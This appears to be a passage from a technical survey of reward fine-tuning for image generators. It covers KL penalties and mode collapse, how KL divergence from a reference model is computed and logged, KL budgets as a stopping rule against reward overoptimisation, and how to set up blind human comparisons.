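Flow-GRPO has the highest reward but the worst score on all four aspects. When 20 human evaluators chose the model that best showed the requested differences in tone, they picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the reference model 26.7%.

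The paper's own method, D²-Align, builds on the observation that HPS-v2.1 overrates glossy images and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. D²-Align learns a similar correction to the prompt's representation inside the reward model, then trains the generator on the corrected reward.

The table does not compare the methods at equal reward. D²-Align's generator trained for only 20 steps and has a lower HPS-v2.1 score than Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which trained for 300. A second experiment allows a comparison at roughly equal reward. Flow-GRPO trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore together also reached 0.343 on HPS-v2.1, but it did worse than D²-Align on all four aspects, scoring 0.133 for style and 0.506 for layout. This comparison is only suggestive because the training rewards differ.

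The layout score can make a model that often miscounts objects look more varied. If one image shows three boats and another shows two, the missing boat counts as a difference in layout.

### Can the KL penalty itself ask for collapse?

A KL penalty should preserve variety because it discourages the model from abandoning images that the reference model makes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formalizes this argument. The ideal solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), which is never zero, so every output keeps some probability. The paper concludes that the model cannot collapse.

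GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same solution to argue nearly the opposite. "Some probability" can be so small that it makes no practical difference. Suppose the reference model draws close-ups and wide shots of the dog equally often, and the reward is 0.02 higher for close-ups. The ideal solution then has these properties:

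| β | Close-ups for each wide shot | Share of close-ups | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 55% | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 485 million | almost 100% | 0.10 |

With β = 0.001, a collapsed policy maximises the objective, so better optimisation would produce collapse more reliably. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When a group is evenly split between two compositions and its scores differ only by composition, this division turns the gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2, which has the same effect as making β a hundred times smaller.

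In GX-Chen and colleagues' second case, the rewards are equal, which is common when the reward is a rule. Suppose GenEval gives full marks to both close-ups and wide shots, but the reference model draws nine close-ups for each wide shot. The exponential factors cancel, so the ideal solution keeps the ratio at nine to one for every β. They count this as a failure because a good kind of output stays rare. The penalty preserves an imbalance the reference model already had, so a comparison with that model would not reveal it.

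The two compositions would be equally common if wide shots earned an extra reward of β · log 9, or about 0.22 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding such a bonus to good outputs that the reference model rarely makes. The bonus improved variety in their tests on language models and models that design molecules. Applying it to an image generator would require approximating the reference model's probability of producing each finished image.

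The argument describes the ideal end of training, which real runs seldom reach. Methods with the same GenEval score differ in variety, which suggests that variety depends on the course of training as well as its end point. Still, a penalty in the objective does not guarantee variety, so developers who use one have to measure variety too.

### When less variety is acceptable

Some of the variety lost in fine-tuning comes from mistakes. The reference model in the DFR study scores 0.63 on GenEval, so part of its variety of 0.30 comes from wrong counts, colours and positions. A model that scores 0.95 makes few of these mistakes, so it can't keep that part of the variety. A fairer baseline would be the variety among only the reference model's images that pass the GenEval check. Mistakes are a much weaker explanation for the gap between 0.22 and 0.10 among the trained models, since they all pass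 about equally often.

Whether other losses of variety are a problem depends on what the developer wants. A developer who wants every picture in one house style doesn't need the reference model's range of styles. Jena and colleagues call this kind of conflict "reference mismatch", and propose a distance that ignores an overall shift from the reference model and penalises only a change in spread. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a related drawback, because pulling images towards the reference model preserves its biases along with its variety.

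How much repetition matters also depends on how the images will be used. Someone who needs a single picture of three boats on a white background may never notice that other seeds give the same one, but a designer choosing among several drafts or anyone using the images as training data will notice at once. Repetition is hardest to defend when the prompt leaves a person's appearance open and every seed gives the same face. A developer who wants a house style can accept less variety in tone and style but set a firm minimum, before training starts, for variety in faces and layout.

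## How KL divergence from the reference model is measured

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same image, so unlike FID and DreamSim variety, it doesn't need a network that turns finished images into features. A run with a KL penalty already estimates it at every update, and a run without one only has to pass its intermediate images through the reference model as well. The logged value depends heavily on how the code calculates it, and the same drift can appear as 10 in one log and 0.0000015 in another.

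### From finished images to denoising steps

For one prompt, KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the average of log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) over images x generated by the fine-tuned model. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If the reference model generates ten images equally often and the fine-tuned model generates only one of them, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

This formula requires the probability of a finished image, which is intractable to compute. Fan and colleagues contrast this with language models, where developers compute the divergence over the whole sequence of decisions because that sequence is the output. An image generator discards its intermediate images and outputs only the final one.

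Fan and colleagues therefore compare the two models one denoising step at a time. Both models add the same amount of noise, with standard deviation s, but may predict different means, μ and μ_ref. As with the ratios in GRPO's clipping rule, the random part of the log ratio averages zero, which leaves

KL of one step = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2s²)

To get a total, a developer samples paths from the fine-tuned model, runs the reference model on the same intermediate images, and adds up the steps:

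path KL = average over paths of the sum of ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2s²) over all steps

The same substitute is standard outside image generation. *JKO-GRPO* (2026), which fine-tunes flow models that control robots, describes it as the usual practice.

### Why the sum is an upper bound

The probability of a path is the probability of its final image times the probability of the earlier steps given that image. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

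path KL = KL of the final images + average KL of the earlier steps given the final image

The last term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Therefore, if both models start from the same noise distribution, the path KL is at least as large as the KL divergence between the models' distributions of final images.

The path KL can be much larger than the KL divergence between the finished images. Suppose the reference model passes through one of two rough sketches, equally often, and both lead to the same distribution of finished images. If fine-tuning makes the first sketch appear 90% of the time and changes nothing else, the KL divergence between the finished images is zero, but the path KL is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Passaro and colleagues criticise the usual penalty because it discourages changes in the denoising process even when they do not affect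 the distribution of images.

### Samplers, noise and step counts

Suppose a sampler takes ten steps and each contributes 1 nat, for a total of 10. If the standard deviation of the noise is halved and the differences between the means stay the same, s² is divided by four, so each step contributes 4 nats and the total is 40. The two models' predictions are still as close as before, but a limit of 20 nats would stop the second run and not the first.

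In Flow-GRPO's sampler the effect is somewhat smaller, because the noise setting also changes the means. The noise at time t has strength a · √(t/(1 − t)), where the developer chooses a. Let u and u_ref be the velocities that the two models predict, and Δt the length of the step. The formula that Liu and colleagues give in DiverseGRPO then simplifies to

KL of one step = (Δt/2) · ((1 − t)/t) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ‖u − u_ref‖²

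The default for a is 0.7 in VeRL-Omni (2026), a training library with code adapted from Flow-GRPO. Lowering it to 0.35 multiplies the KL by 2.9 if the velocities differ by the same amount. In theory, the sampler's correction keeps the distribution of images the same for every a, so changing a changes the bound on the divergence between the images but not the divergence itself. With this sampler, the bound is tightest at a = √2. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same dependence to look for the noise setting that gives the smallest KL for a given change in velocity.

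The factor (1 − t)/t is 1/9 at t = 0.9 and 9 at t = 0.1. A velocity difference late in denoising, at t = 0.1, therefore counts 81 times as much as an equal one at t = 0.9, when the composition takes shape. DiverseGRPO (Liu et al.) replaces the KL penalty with half the squared difference between the means, applied only in the first four steps. Because this penalty leaves out the noise variance, its value is not in nats.

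The path KL also depends on the number of steps. If the steps are evenly spaced and the velocity difference is the same at every t, the factors Δt · (1 − t)/t add up to 1.93 for ten steps and 3.28 for 40. The path KL is 70% higher with 40 steps because more of them fall close to t = 0. A threshold in nats therefore applies only to the sampler, noise level and number of steps the developer set it for.

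### Summed or averaged

In these formulas, ‖μ − μ_ref‖² is the sum of squared differences over every number in the latent, the compressed image that the generator works on. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the latent of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. The Flow-GRPO code in VeRL-Omni averages the squared differences instead of summing them. The Flow-GRPO objective also averages over the denoising steps.

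There is a further difference between samplers. With VeRL-Omni's default sampler, the code divides by a noise variance that leaves out Δt, which makes the result smaller by a factor of Δt. With its DanceGRPO sampler, the variance includes Δt. These are the possible values for ten equal steps of 1 nat each:

| Calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum over steps and latent numbers (path KL) | 10 |
| Average over steps, sum over latent numbers | 1 |
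| Average over both, DanceGRPO sampler | 0.000015 |
| Average over both, default sampler | 0.0000015 |

The last value is about 6.6 million times smaller than the path KL. With those settings, a logged value of 0.001 would correspond to a path KL of more than 6,500 nats.

With both of these samplers, VeRL-Omni averages the log-probabilities of the steps over the latent, just as it averages the KL. The push from the reward shrinks by the same factor as the penalty, so the averaging alone does not weaken the penalty, though the missing Δt does. The averaged KL is still useful for following a trend within a single run, because dividing by a constant does not change the shape of the curve.

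The logs may also contain a KL divergence from a different model. VeRL-Omni records "ppo_kl", which compares the model being updated with the version that made the current training images. That version changes throughout training, so ppo_kl can stay close to zero while many small updates move the model far from the reference model. VeRL-Omni's *Flow-DPPO* (2026) limits this type of divergence, with a suggested threshold of 0.00001 per denoising step. The threshold applies to an average over the latent, so for a latent of 65,536 numbers it corresponds to a total of about 0.66 nats per step.

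### Deterministic samplers and velocity differences

A finished flow model usually runs without added noise, so the standard deviation s is zero and the formula no longer applies. If the two means differ, a step that is certain under one model is impossible under the other, so the path KL is infinite. CPS, one of the noisy samplers in VeRL-Omni, has the same problem in its last step, where its noise shrinks to zero.

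The divergence between the final images can still be finite, because the starting noise is random. A developer could calculate an image's probability from how much the denoising steps stretch or compress the space around it, but this takes a lot of computation in 65,536 dimensions. Developers therefore usually measure the path KL with the noisy training sampler, although users get images from the deterministic one. The two samplers should produce the same distribution of images in the limit of many small steps, but with ten steps the bound applies only approximately to the images that users see.

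DiffusionNFT and RAM, which do not use the probabilities of denoising steps, instead mix the model's own images with fresh noise and penalise the plain squared difference between the velocities:

average of ‖u − u_ref‖²

This mean squared error (MSE) works with any sampler, but it is not a KL divergence. Passaro and colleagues note that it equals the path KL only if each t has the right weight. Without those weights, a difference at t = 0.9 counts as much as one at t = 0.1. No single conversion factor can turn the average into nats, because the KL depends on where along the path the velocities differ. VeRL-Omni logs the quantity as "ref_kl_loss" for DiffusionNFT, but its documentation more accurately calls it "reference prediction MSE".

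### Reverse and forward KL

The measures so far use images from the fine-tuned model. Researchers call this direction the reverse KL. The forward KL uses images from the reference model instead:

KL(p_ref ‖ p) = average of log(p_ref(x) / p(x)) over images x from p_ref

The two directions are sensitive to different changes. Suppose the reference model draws a dog in close-up half the time and in a wide shot the other half. The last row of the table shows a separate case, in which fine-tuning introduces a garish kind of picture that the reference model draws once in a million images:

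| Change after fine-tuning | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Close-ups rise from 50% to 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Close-ups rise from 50% to 100% | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Garish pictures rise from one in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 0.11 |

The reverse KL is almost the same whether a composition is rare or has disappeared. The forward KL rises sharply when a composition disappears, but the garish pictures barely affect it because its sample contains almost none of them.

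Ye and colleagues raise another objection to the reverse KL. The reward can push the fine-tuned model towards intermediate images unlike any that the reference model saw in training. The reference model's predictions on such images are unreliable, so a small difference between the two models doesn't guarantee that the image is normal. In one of their video runs, noise textures appeared even though the reverse KL had levelled off. This fits their explanation, but the textures could have another cause.

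### The diffusion loss as a forward KL

The forward KL is the average of log p_ref(x) minus the average of log p(x), both over images from the reference model. The first average does not depend on the fine-tuned model, so a developer can track changes in the forward KL by computing only the average log p(x) of a fixed set of these images under each checkpoint.

The ordinary training loss provides an estimate. It mixes an image x₀ with noise x₁ and compares the predicted velocity with the correct one:

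loss = average of w(t) · ‖u(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here w(t) is the weight at time t. Ye and colleagues cite a classical result that, for diffusion models with the right weights, the corresponding loss equals a forward path KL plus a constant. The derivation resembles the one for the reverse KL. Given the original image, the correct denoising step is a Gaussian with a known mean, and the model's step is a Gaussian with a predicted mean. The KL divergence between them is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance. The difference between the means is proportional to the model's error in predicting the noise.

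A developer can cancel the constant by subtracting the reference model's loss on the same images. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two originals, and the correct velocity is 2 for one and 4 for the other. The reference model predicts the average, 3, and has a loss of 1. If the fine-tuned model predicts 3.5, its loss is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25. The increase of 0.25 equals the squared difference between the two predictions, (3.5 − 3)². Subtracting the losses therefore gives a squared velocity difference, measured on the reference model's images rather than the fine-tuned model's.

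Monitoring this takes little compute because it requires no new images. The developer chooses one set of images, noises and times and reuses it at every checkpoint, so that chance differences do not hide a small rise in the divergence. The result is in nats only if it uses the weights from the derivation. Ordinary training often uses simpler weights.

The choice of images matters, as it does for FID. A rising loss on the reference model's own images indicates drift. Loss on photographs measures how well the model fits photographs, so it can fall if fine-tuning makes the model's output more photographic.

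Some methods also train on this loss. Fan and colleagues used a forward KL penalty in a supervised version of their method, which learns from a fixed set of the original model's images. DDRL, by Ye and colleagues, replaces the reverse KL penalty in reinforcement learning with the diffusion loss on real or synthetic data. Swapping the penalties alone would change the ideal solution, so DDRL also transforms the reward to keep the solution proportional to the data distribution times exp(reward/β). A developer who trains this way needs a separate set of images for monitoring, because training on a set of images may by itself keep the loss on them low.

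## KL budgets as a stopping rule

A KL budget limits the KL divergence, measured in nats, between the fine-tuned model and the reference model. It is attractive as a stopping rule because it doesn't require judging image quality. The developer picks a limit, say 20 nats, and ends training when the measured divergence reaches it. This works only if image quality starts to fall at a predictable divergence. The best evidence for this comes from language models, and the evidence from image generators is mixed.

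### Penalty, target and threshold

A KL penalty subtracts β · KL from the training objective, with β fixed in advance. It makes divergence costly but sets no limit on it. The divergence settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and the developer finds out where that is only by training the model. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's images for a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The ideal solution then raises the average reward by s²/β, and its divergence is

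KL = s² / (2β²)

With s = 0.2, a β of 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 2 nats, and a β of 0.05 gives 8 nats. Doubling the reward's spread would quadruple the divergence at the same β.

With a KL target, the developer chooses a divergence and the training code adjusts β to maintain it. For example, the code might raise β by 10% whenever the measured divergence is above the target and lower β by 10% whenever the divergence is below it. Training can then continue indefinitely at about the same distance from the reference model.

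Of the ways to limit KL divergence, only a threshold is a stopping rule. Training ends when the divergence reaches the threshold, which has no effect on earlier updates.

Published image methods mostly use penalties. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues approximated a divergence target by hand, tuning β until the divergence stayed small and nearly constant. They settled on 0.04 for GenEval and OCR and 0.01 for PickScore. In GARDO, He and colleagues set a threshold, but when the divergence crosses it they replace the reference model instead of ending the run. Neither paper describes stopping a run at a set divergence, and neither do DDRL by Ye and colleagues or GDRO by Wang and colleagues. Their results therefore show how well penalties work, but give only indirect evidence of how well stopping at a threshold would work.

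### The curve behind the idea

The idea of a budget owes much to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then trained a language model against each smaller reward model, without a KL penalty, and tracked both the smaller model's score and the true reward.

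The true reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, its change from the starting point followed

true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b, which the paper calls α and β, come from fitting the curve, and b has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty. The slope of the curve is a − b · log d − b. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

d = exp(a/b − 1), or KL = exp(2a/b − 2)

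As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4. The peak is then at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a divergence of about 20 nats:

| KL (nats) | True reward | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.71 | 95% |
| 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 40 | 1.66 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 44% |
| 148 | 0 | 0% |

The peak is broad, so stopping at half or twice the best divergence loses little of the possible gain. But its position is very sensitive to the constants, moving from 7 nats with b = 0.5 to 106 with b = 0.3. If the real value of b is 0.4, a developer who assumed 0.3 would stop at 106 nats and keep only 38% of the possible gain, while one who assumed 0.5 would stop at 7 nats and keep 91%. A small budget is therefore safer when the constants are uncertain.

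Some results suggest that a budget can carry over from one run to another. The constant a was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while b changed smoothly with size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for other sizes. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters also peaked at almost the same divergence when trained on the same reward model.

A budget does not carry over between training methods, however. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It followed a different formula from reinforcement learning and used far less KL for a similar amount of optimisation. They point out that some changes to a model add to the divergence without affecting either reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially within a small budget.

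How fast the divergence grows also affects how often to save checkpoints. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At that rate, a run that reaches 20 nats after 1,000 steps reaches 40 after about 1,400.

Fitting such a curve for an image generator would require many checkpoints, each with a measured divergence and a trusted quality score. Liu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both compare different penalty strengths, but neither group fits quality as a function of KL. The gold score from the GRPO-Guard experiments, an average of three judges, could stand in for the true reward, although the judges may share errors. The constants from language models cannot be used here, because an image generator's path KL also counts changes in the discarded intermediate images and depends on the sampler.

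### How the budget grows with preference data

A reward model trained on more human choices should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. In their simplified model, the true rewards of all possible outputs are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns from M comparisons between two outputs, and each prompt makes a share p of all outputs relevant. With a budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward over the reference model is at most

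σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits. First, a KL divergence of K nats can shift the mean of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons give information about at most 2M outputs, so a model can at best pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant outputs in the data. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

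Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this limit on the true reward, but it can still allow the model to exploit errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget of about log(pM). If every output is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), this is 9.2 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 13.8 nats for a million, so a hundred times as much data adds only 4.6 nats. The theory does not determine the budget exactly, because the gain they prove achievable stops growing earlier, at log(p√(2M)), or about 7.3 nats for a million comparisons in the same case.

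Tests of the formula on language models used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. Growth with the square root of log M fitted the results closely (R² between 97% and 99%) and better than linear or square-root growth did. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of outputs, so they do not show that the same budget suits reinforcement learning.

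The slow growth is about all that developers of image generators can use from this formula. OCR and GenEval rewards are rule-based, so they have no comparisons to count as M. For a learned reward such as PickScore, a developer can look up M but does not know p, which expresses how informative comparisons for some prompts are about others. The formula also assumes that a reward model does not generalise at all beyond the images in its data, whereas real ones do to some extent.

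### What a budget can guarantee

The limit of σ√(2K) applies to the reward's error as well as to the true reward. The training reward is again r = v + e, where v is the true value of an image and e is the error. If the errors of the reference model's images follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.05, a divergence of 2 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.05 · √4 = 0.10. If the logged reward has risen by 0.15, the true value must then have risen by at least 0.05, which the reward curve alone could not show.

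The path KL is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images, so the guarantee also holds for the path KL. But the guarantee quickly becomes too weak to be useful as the path KL grows. At 200 nats, the average error could rise by up to 1.0, the full range of the OCR reward.

The guarantee also assumes that large errors are very rare. It fails if errors are heavy-tailed, for example if the share of reference images with an error above x is 1/x². One image in a million then has an error above 1,000. If fine-tuning makes these images 1% of the output, the average error rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only 0.08 nats. If images with an error above one million become 0.1% of the output, the average error rises by at least about 1,000, and the divergence is only 0.02 nats. Any budget above zero therefore allows the average error to grow without limit. The other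 99.9% of images can stay as they were, so the main harm is a very large rise in reward without any real improvement.

This argument matters less for rewards between 0 and 1, whose errors cannot have such a tail. GRPO also weakens it by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each group, so in a group of 24 images no advantage can exceed √23, or about 4.8, however extreme the score. Methods that back-propagate through a learned reward do not have this cap.

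A budget can also be too small. If the reference model succeeds on a share s₀ of prompts and the fine-tuned model on a share s, the average divergence between their images must be at least

s · log(s/s₀) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − s₀))

Raising GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% therefore takes at least 0.29 nats of KL divergence. A model could reach this minimum by making successful images more often while keeping the mix of images the same within the successes and within the failures. Any divergence beyond the minimum comes from other changes, which may be good or bad.

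### Evidence that penalties protect images

The clearest evidence in favour of limiting KL comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a penalty. The task score in the table is the training reward on test prompts, and the other scores are from automatic judges on DrawBench:

| Model | Task score | Aesthetic Score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
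| Reference model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| OCR, penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Because the task scores are nearly equal, this is close to a matched-reward comparison. With GenEval and OCR, the penalty prevented most of the loss on the Aesthetic Score and DeQA, and it turned a loss on ImageReward and UnifiedReward into a gain. With PickScore, the two models' judge scores are almost equal, but the model trained with the penalty produced more varied pictures than the one trained without it, which drew nearly the same picture for every seed. Liu and colleagues show this difference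 with example pictures but do not measure it. They also report that the penalty lengthens training and that reward hacking still occurs for certain prompts.

They conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Gao and colleagues had concluded the opposite for language models, where the true reward at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the strength of the penalty.

The two results may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same KL divergence, while Liu and colleagues compared them at the same training reward. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty gives a higher training reward at a given divergence, so a run with a penalty reaches a given training reward at a lower divergence. If two runs with the same training reward are both past the peak in true reward, the one with the penalty is closer to the peak and has the higher true reward.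 Liu and colleagues' result is therefore what we would expect from the curve. Comparing image quality at the same KL divergence would settle the question. If the penalty still helped, a KL threshold could not replace it.

Ye and colleagues repeated the OCR comparison on the same image generator and found a smaller benefit from the KL penalty. They stopped both runs at a similar OCR score, about 0.85. ImageReward fell from 1.13 for the reference model to 0.80 without the penalty and 1.03 with it. CLIPScore fell from 0.321 to 0.309 without the penalty and 0.313 with it. The loss in ImageReward was therefore about 70% smaller with the penalty, but the loss in CLIPScore was only a third smaller. The run without the penalty also used the same starting noise for all images of a prompt, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

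A penalty can suppress useful learning as well. He and colleagues trained models for 2,000 steps to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten, which the reference model almost never managed:

| β | Accuracy on trained counts | Accuracy on ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

The penalty of 0.04 limited the model's progress on a real skill, since drawing ten objects correctly is hard to fake. Longer training would probably close part of the gap. But learning a skill that the reference model lacks always requires a large change in probabilities, and KL divergence does not distinguish that change from a harmful one.

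### A flat divergence with worsening images

The most direct evidence against relying on KL is the video run in which Ye and colleagues set β to 0.1, ten times the value in their main comparisons. They saw noise textures even though the divergence had stayed flat since about the middle of training. A KL threshold above that level would never have stopped the run.

Besides the unreliable reference model, they point to small differences at each denoising step, which can add up to a large shift over the whole path. But a KL budget can miss reward hacking even without either problem. Suppose the reference model makes crisp street signs once in a thousand images and noise textures equally often. Raising either to 10% of the output gives a divergence of 0.37 nats. A model that started with 10% signs and gradually replaced them with textures could therefore end at the same divergence as it started.

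This was a single illustrative run, but a wider search for a good β went no better. Ye and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1, and after 256 training iterations the Flow-GRPO models were worse than the original at every value. In a blind vote, people preferred the original model's videos. Halving the iterations and using a β of 0.01 avoided the worst artefacts but barely raised the reward. For the smaller model, the average text-to-video reward was 0.408 both before and after training.

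Even where a penalty works, the right strength depends on the task. Wang and colleagues varied β in their method, GDRO, on FLUX.1-dev. With the OCR reward, a β of 6 brought the score close to 0.85 within about 100 steps, but the corrected score, which also takes image quality into account, soon dropped. A β of 12 made both scores higher and steadier. With GenEval, a β of 6 did better than 12 on both scores, but a β of 4 made the model collapse.

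They suggest that correcting a few letters changes an image much less than correcting the number, position or type of objects, so GenEval needs a looser limit. This is plausible, but they also weighted another part of the training loss differently in the two tasks, and they do not report the divergence each β produced. If the explanation is right, a threshold would also have to differ between tasks, and a developer who trains on both rewards at once might have no single budget that suits both.

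### A ten per cent rise in the diffusion loss

Ye and colleagues mention another possible warning sign, a rise of more than 10% in a checkpoint's diffusion loss, which tracks the forward KL. Checkpoints past that threshold produce mostly hacked outputs. This loss does not use the fine-tuned model's own images, so it avoids the problem of an unreliable reference model.

There is little evidence for the 10% figure. Ye and colleagues say only that exceeding it could indicate reward hacking. They do not report how many checkpoints they examined, how many hacked ones stayed below 10%, or how many good ones exceeded it.

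A percentage increase in diffusion loss is also a poor measure of drift, because much of the loss is unavoidable. In the earlier example with correct velocities of 2 and 4, changing the prediction from 3 to 3.5 raised the loss by 25%, from 1 to 1.25. If the correct velocities were 1 and 5, the same change would raise the loss by only 6%, from 4 to 4.25. The model has drifted equally far in both cases, but only the first would set off the alarm.

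The 10% figure may therefore apply only to similar videos, noise levels and loss weights. To find a suitable limit for another model, a developer could compute the loss on a fixed set of images at every checkpoint of a few early runs and note how much it had risen when people first saw damage. The absolute rise is easier to interpret than the percentage.

### Penalties that adapt and references that move

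Several methods respond to these problems by changing the penalty during training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (CRD) multiplies β by each image's reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so an image with an OCR reward of 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty. This lets the model move further from the reference model on images that score poorly than on images that score well. In the paper's tests, this sped up training with little visible loss of quality, though the only evidence for quality is example images. GARDO also varies the penalty between images, applying it only where the auxiliary judges' scores conflict with the reward.

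GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold or a maximum number of steps has passed. This resets the measured divergence to zero, and training continues. According to He and colleagues, a fixed reference becomes a greater obstacle as the model improves.

After such a replacement, a budget limits only the distance from the latest copy. CRD's paper shows what this does in the ideal case where training reaches the exact solution each time. Every stage multiplies the probability of an image by exp(reward/β), so after n stages the distribution is proportional to

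p_ref(x) · exp(n · r(x) / β)

This is the solution for a single stage with β divided by n. For example, ten stages with a β of 0.1 end where one stage with a β of 0.01 would.

The total divergence can grow faster than the number of stages. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature, such as the size of the lettering, which follows a bell curve in the reference model's images. If each stage moves the average by two standard deviations, each stage has a divergence of 2 nats from the one before. After five stages the average has moved by ten standard deviations, and the divergence from the original model is 50 nats. If the log showed only the divergence from the latest copy, the logged value would never have exceeded 2 nats.

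Real runs with a moving reference show some of this drift. In CRD's experiments with the OCR reward, the reward rose faster when the reference quickly followed the current model. But the divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the images ended up as plain text on flat backgrounds. CRD therefore keeps a second penalty on divergence from the original model throughout training.

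GARDO degraded less. Between 600 and 1,400 steps of OCR training, its OCR score rose from 0.92 to 0.96. HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, slightly below the reference model's 9.70, and ImageReward fell from 0.92 to 0.87, still above the reference model's 0.83. These losses are small, but in the direction one would expect if drift accumulates.

A developer who uses a moving reference should therefore also log the divergence from the original model. This is easy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so switching off the added weights restores the original model. Running a few hundred images through the original model at each checkpoint is enough to follow the trend.

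### Scaling back the changes

LoRA also offers an alternative to stopping training at the right moment. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by back-propagating through the reward. When they used the Aesthetic Score as the reward and 45 prompts that each named an animal, the images improved at first, but the model eventually produced very similar high-scoring pictures. They also show that multiplying the LoRA weights by a factor λ produces models between the original (λ = 0) and the fully trained one (λ = 1).

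For small changes, the difference between the two models' predictions is roughly proportional to λ, so the path KL is roughly proportional to λ². A developer whose model has reached 80 nats could therefore return to about 20 by setting λ to 0.5, without retraining. The approximation gets worse for large changes, so the developer has to measure the path KL again after scaling.

Scaling back a model shrinks every learned change by the same factor, whereas an earlier checkpoint with the same KL divergence contains only what the model learned first. The earlier checkpoint may produce better pictures if the harmful changes came late in training. Trying several values of λ takes little time, but the best one has to be chosen by looking at the pictures, because KL divergence does not measure picture quality.

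## Blind human comparison

Automatic judges, FID and KL divergence give only indirect evidence of which checkpoint makes the best pictures. People's choices in a blind comparison are the closest available measure of the true objective, but the result depends heavily on how the developer sets up the test, including how many prompts it uses and what the raters see.

### Setting up the test

The basic test compares a fine-tuned checkpoint with the reference model:

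1. Choose prompts that played no part in training or in the selection of the checkpoint.
2. Run both models on each prompt with the same random seed, and use the first image from each.
3. Hide the model names.
4. Place the two images side by side, and decide at random which one goes on the left.
5. Ask separately which image looks better and which matches the prompt better.
6. Let raters answer "no difference" to either question.
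7. When comparing several fine-tuned models, include the reference model as well.

Hand-picking images can be enough to decide the result. If a developer generates four images with one model and shows the best of them next to a single image from an equally good rival, the hand-picked image wins 80% of the time, because each of the five images is equally likely to be the best and four of them come from the first model.

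The prompts should also cover skills that the reward doesn't measure. A test with only prompts for signs and labels can show that OCR training has damaged street scenes, but not that it has changed the model's portraits.

If a rater tends to favour the left-hand image, random placement keeps this habit from helping either model. Without a tie option, raters who see no difference have to guess, which pulls the result towards 50%.

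Separate questions matter because reward fine-tuning often improves one quality at the expense of another. If raters are asked only which image is better, each has to decide how much a readable sign matters compared with a pleasant street, and two people who see the same things may vote differently. The people who labelled the training data for *HPSv3++* therefore made separate choices for prompt match and aesthetic quality. Aesthetic quality covered beauty, plausible anatomy, clear faces, realistic textures and the absence of obvious AI artefacts.

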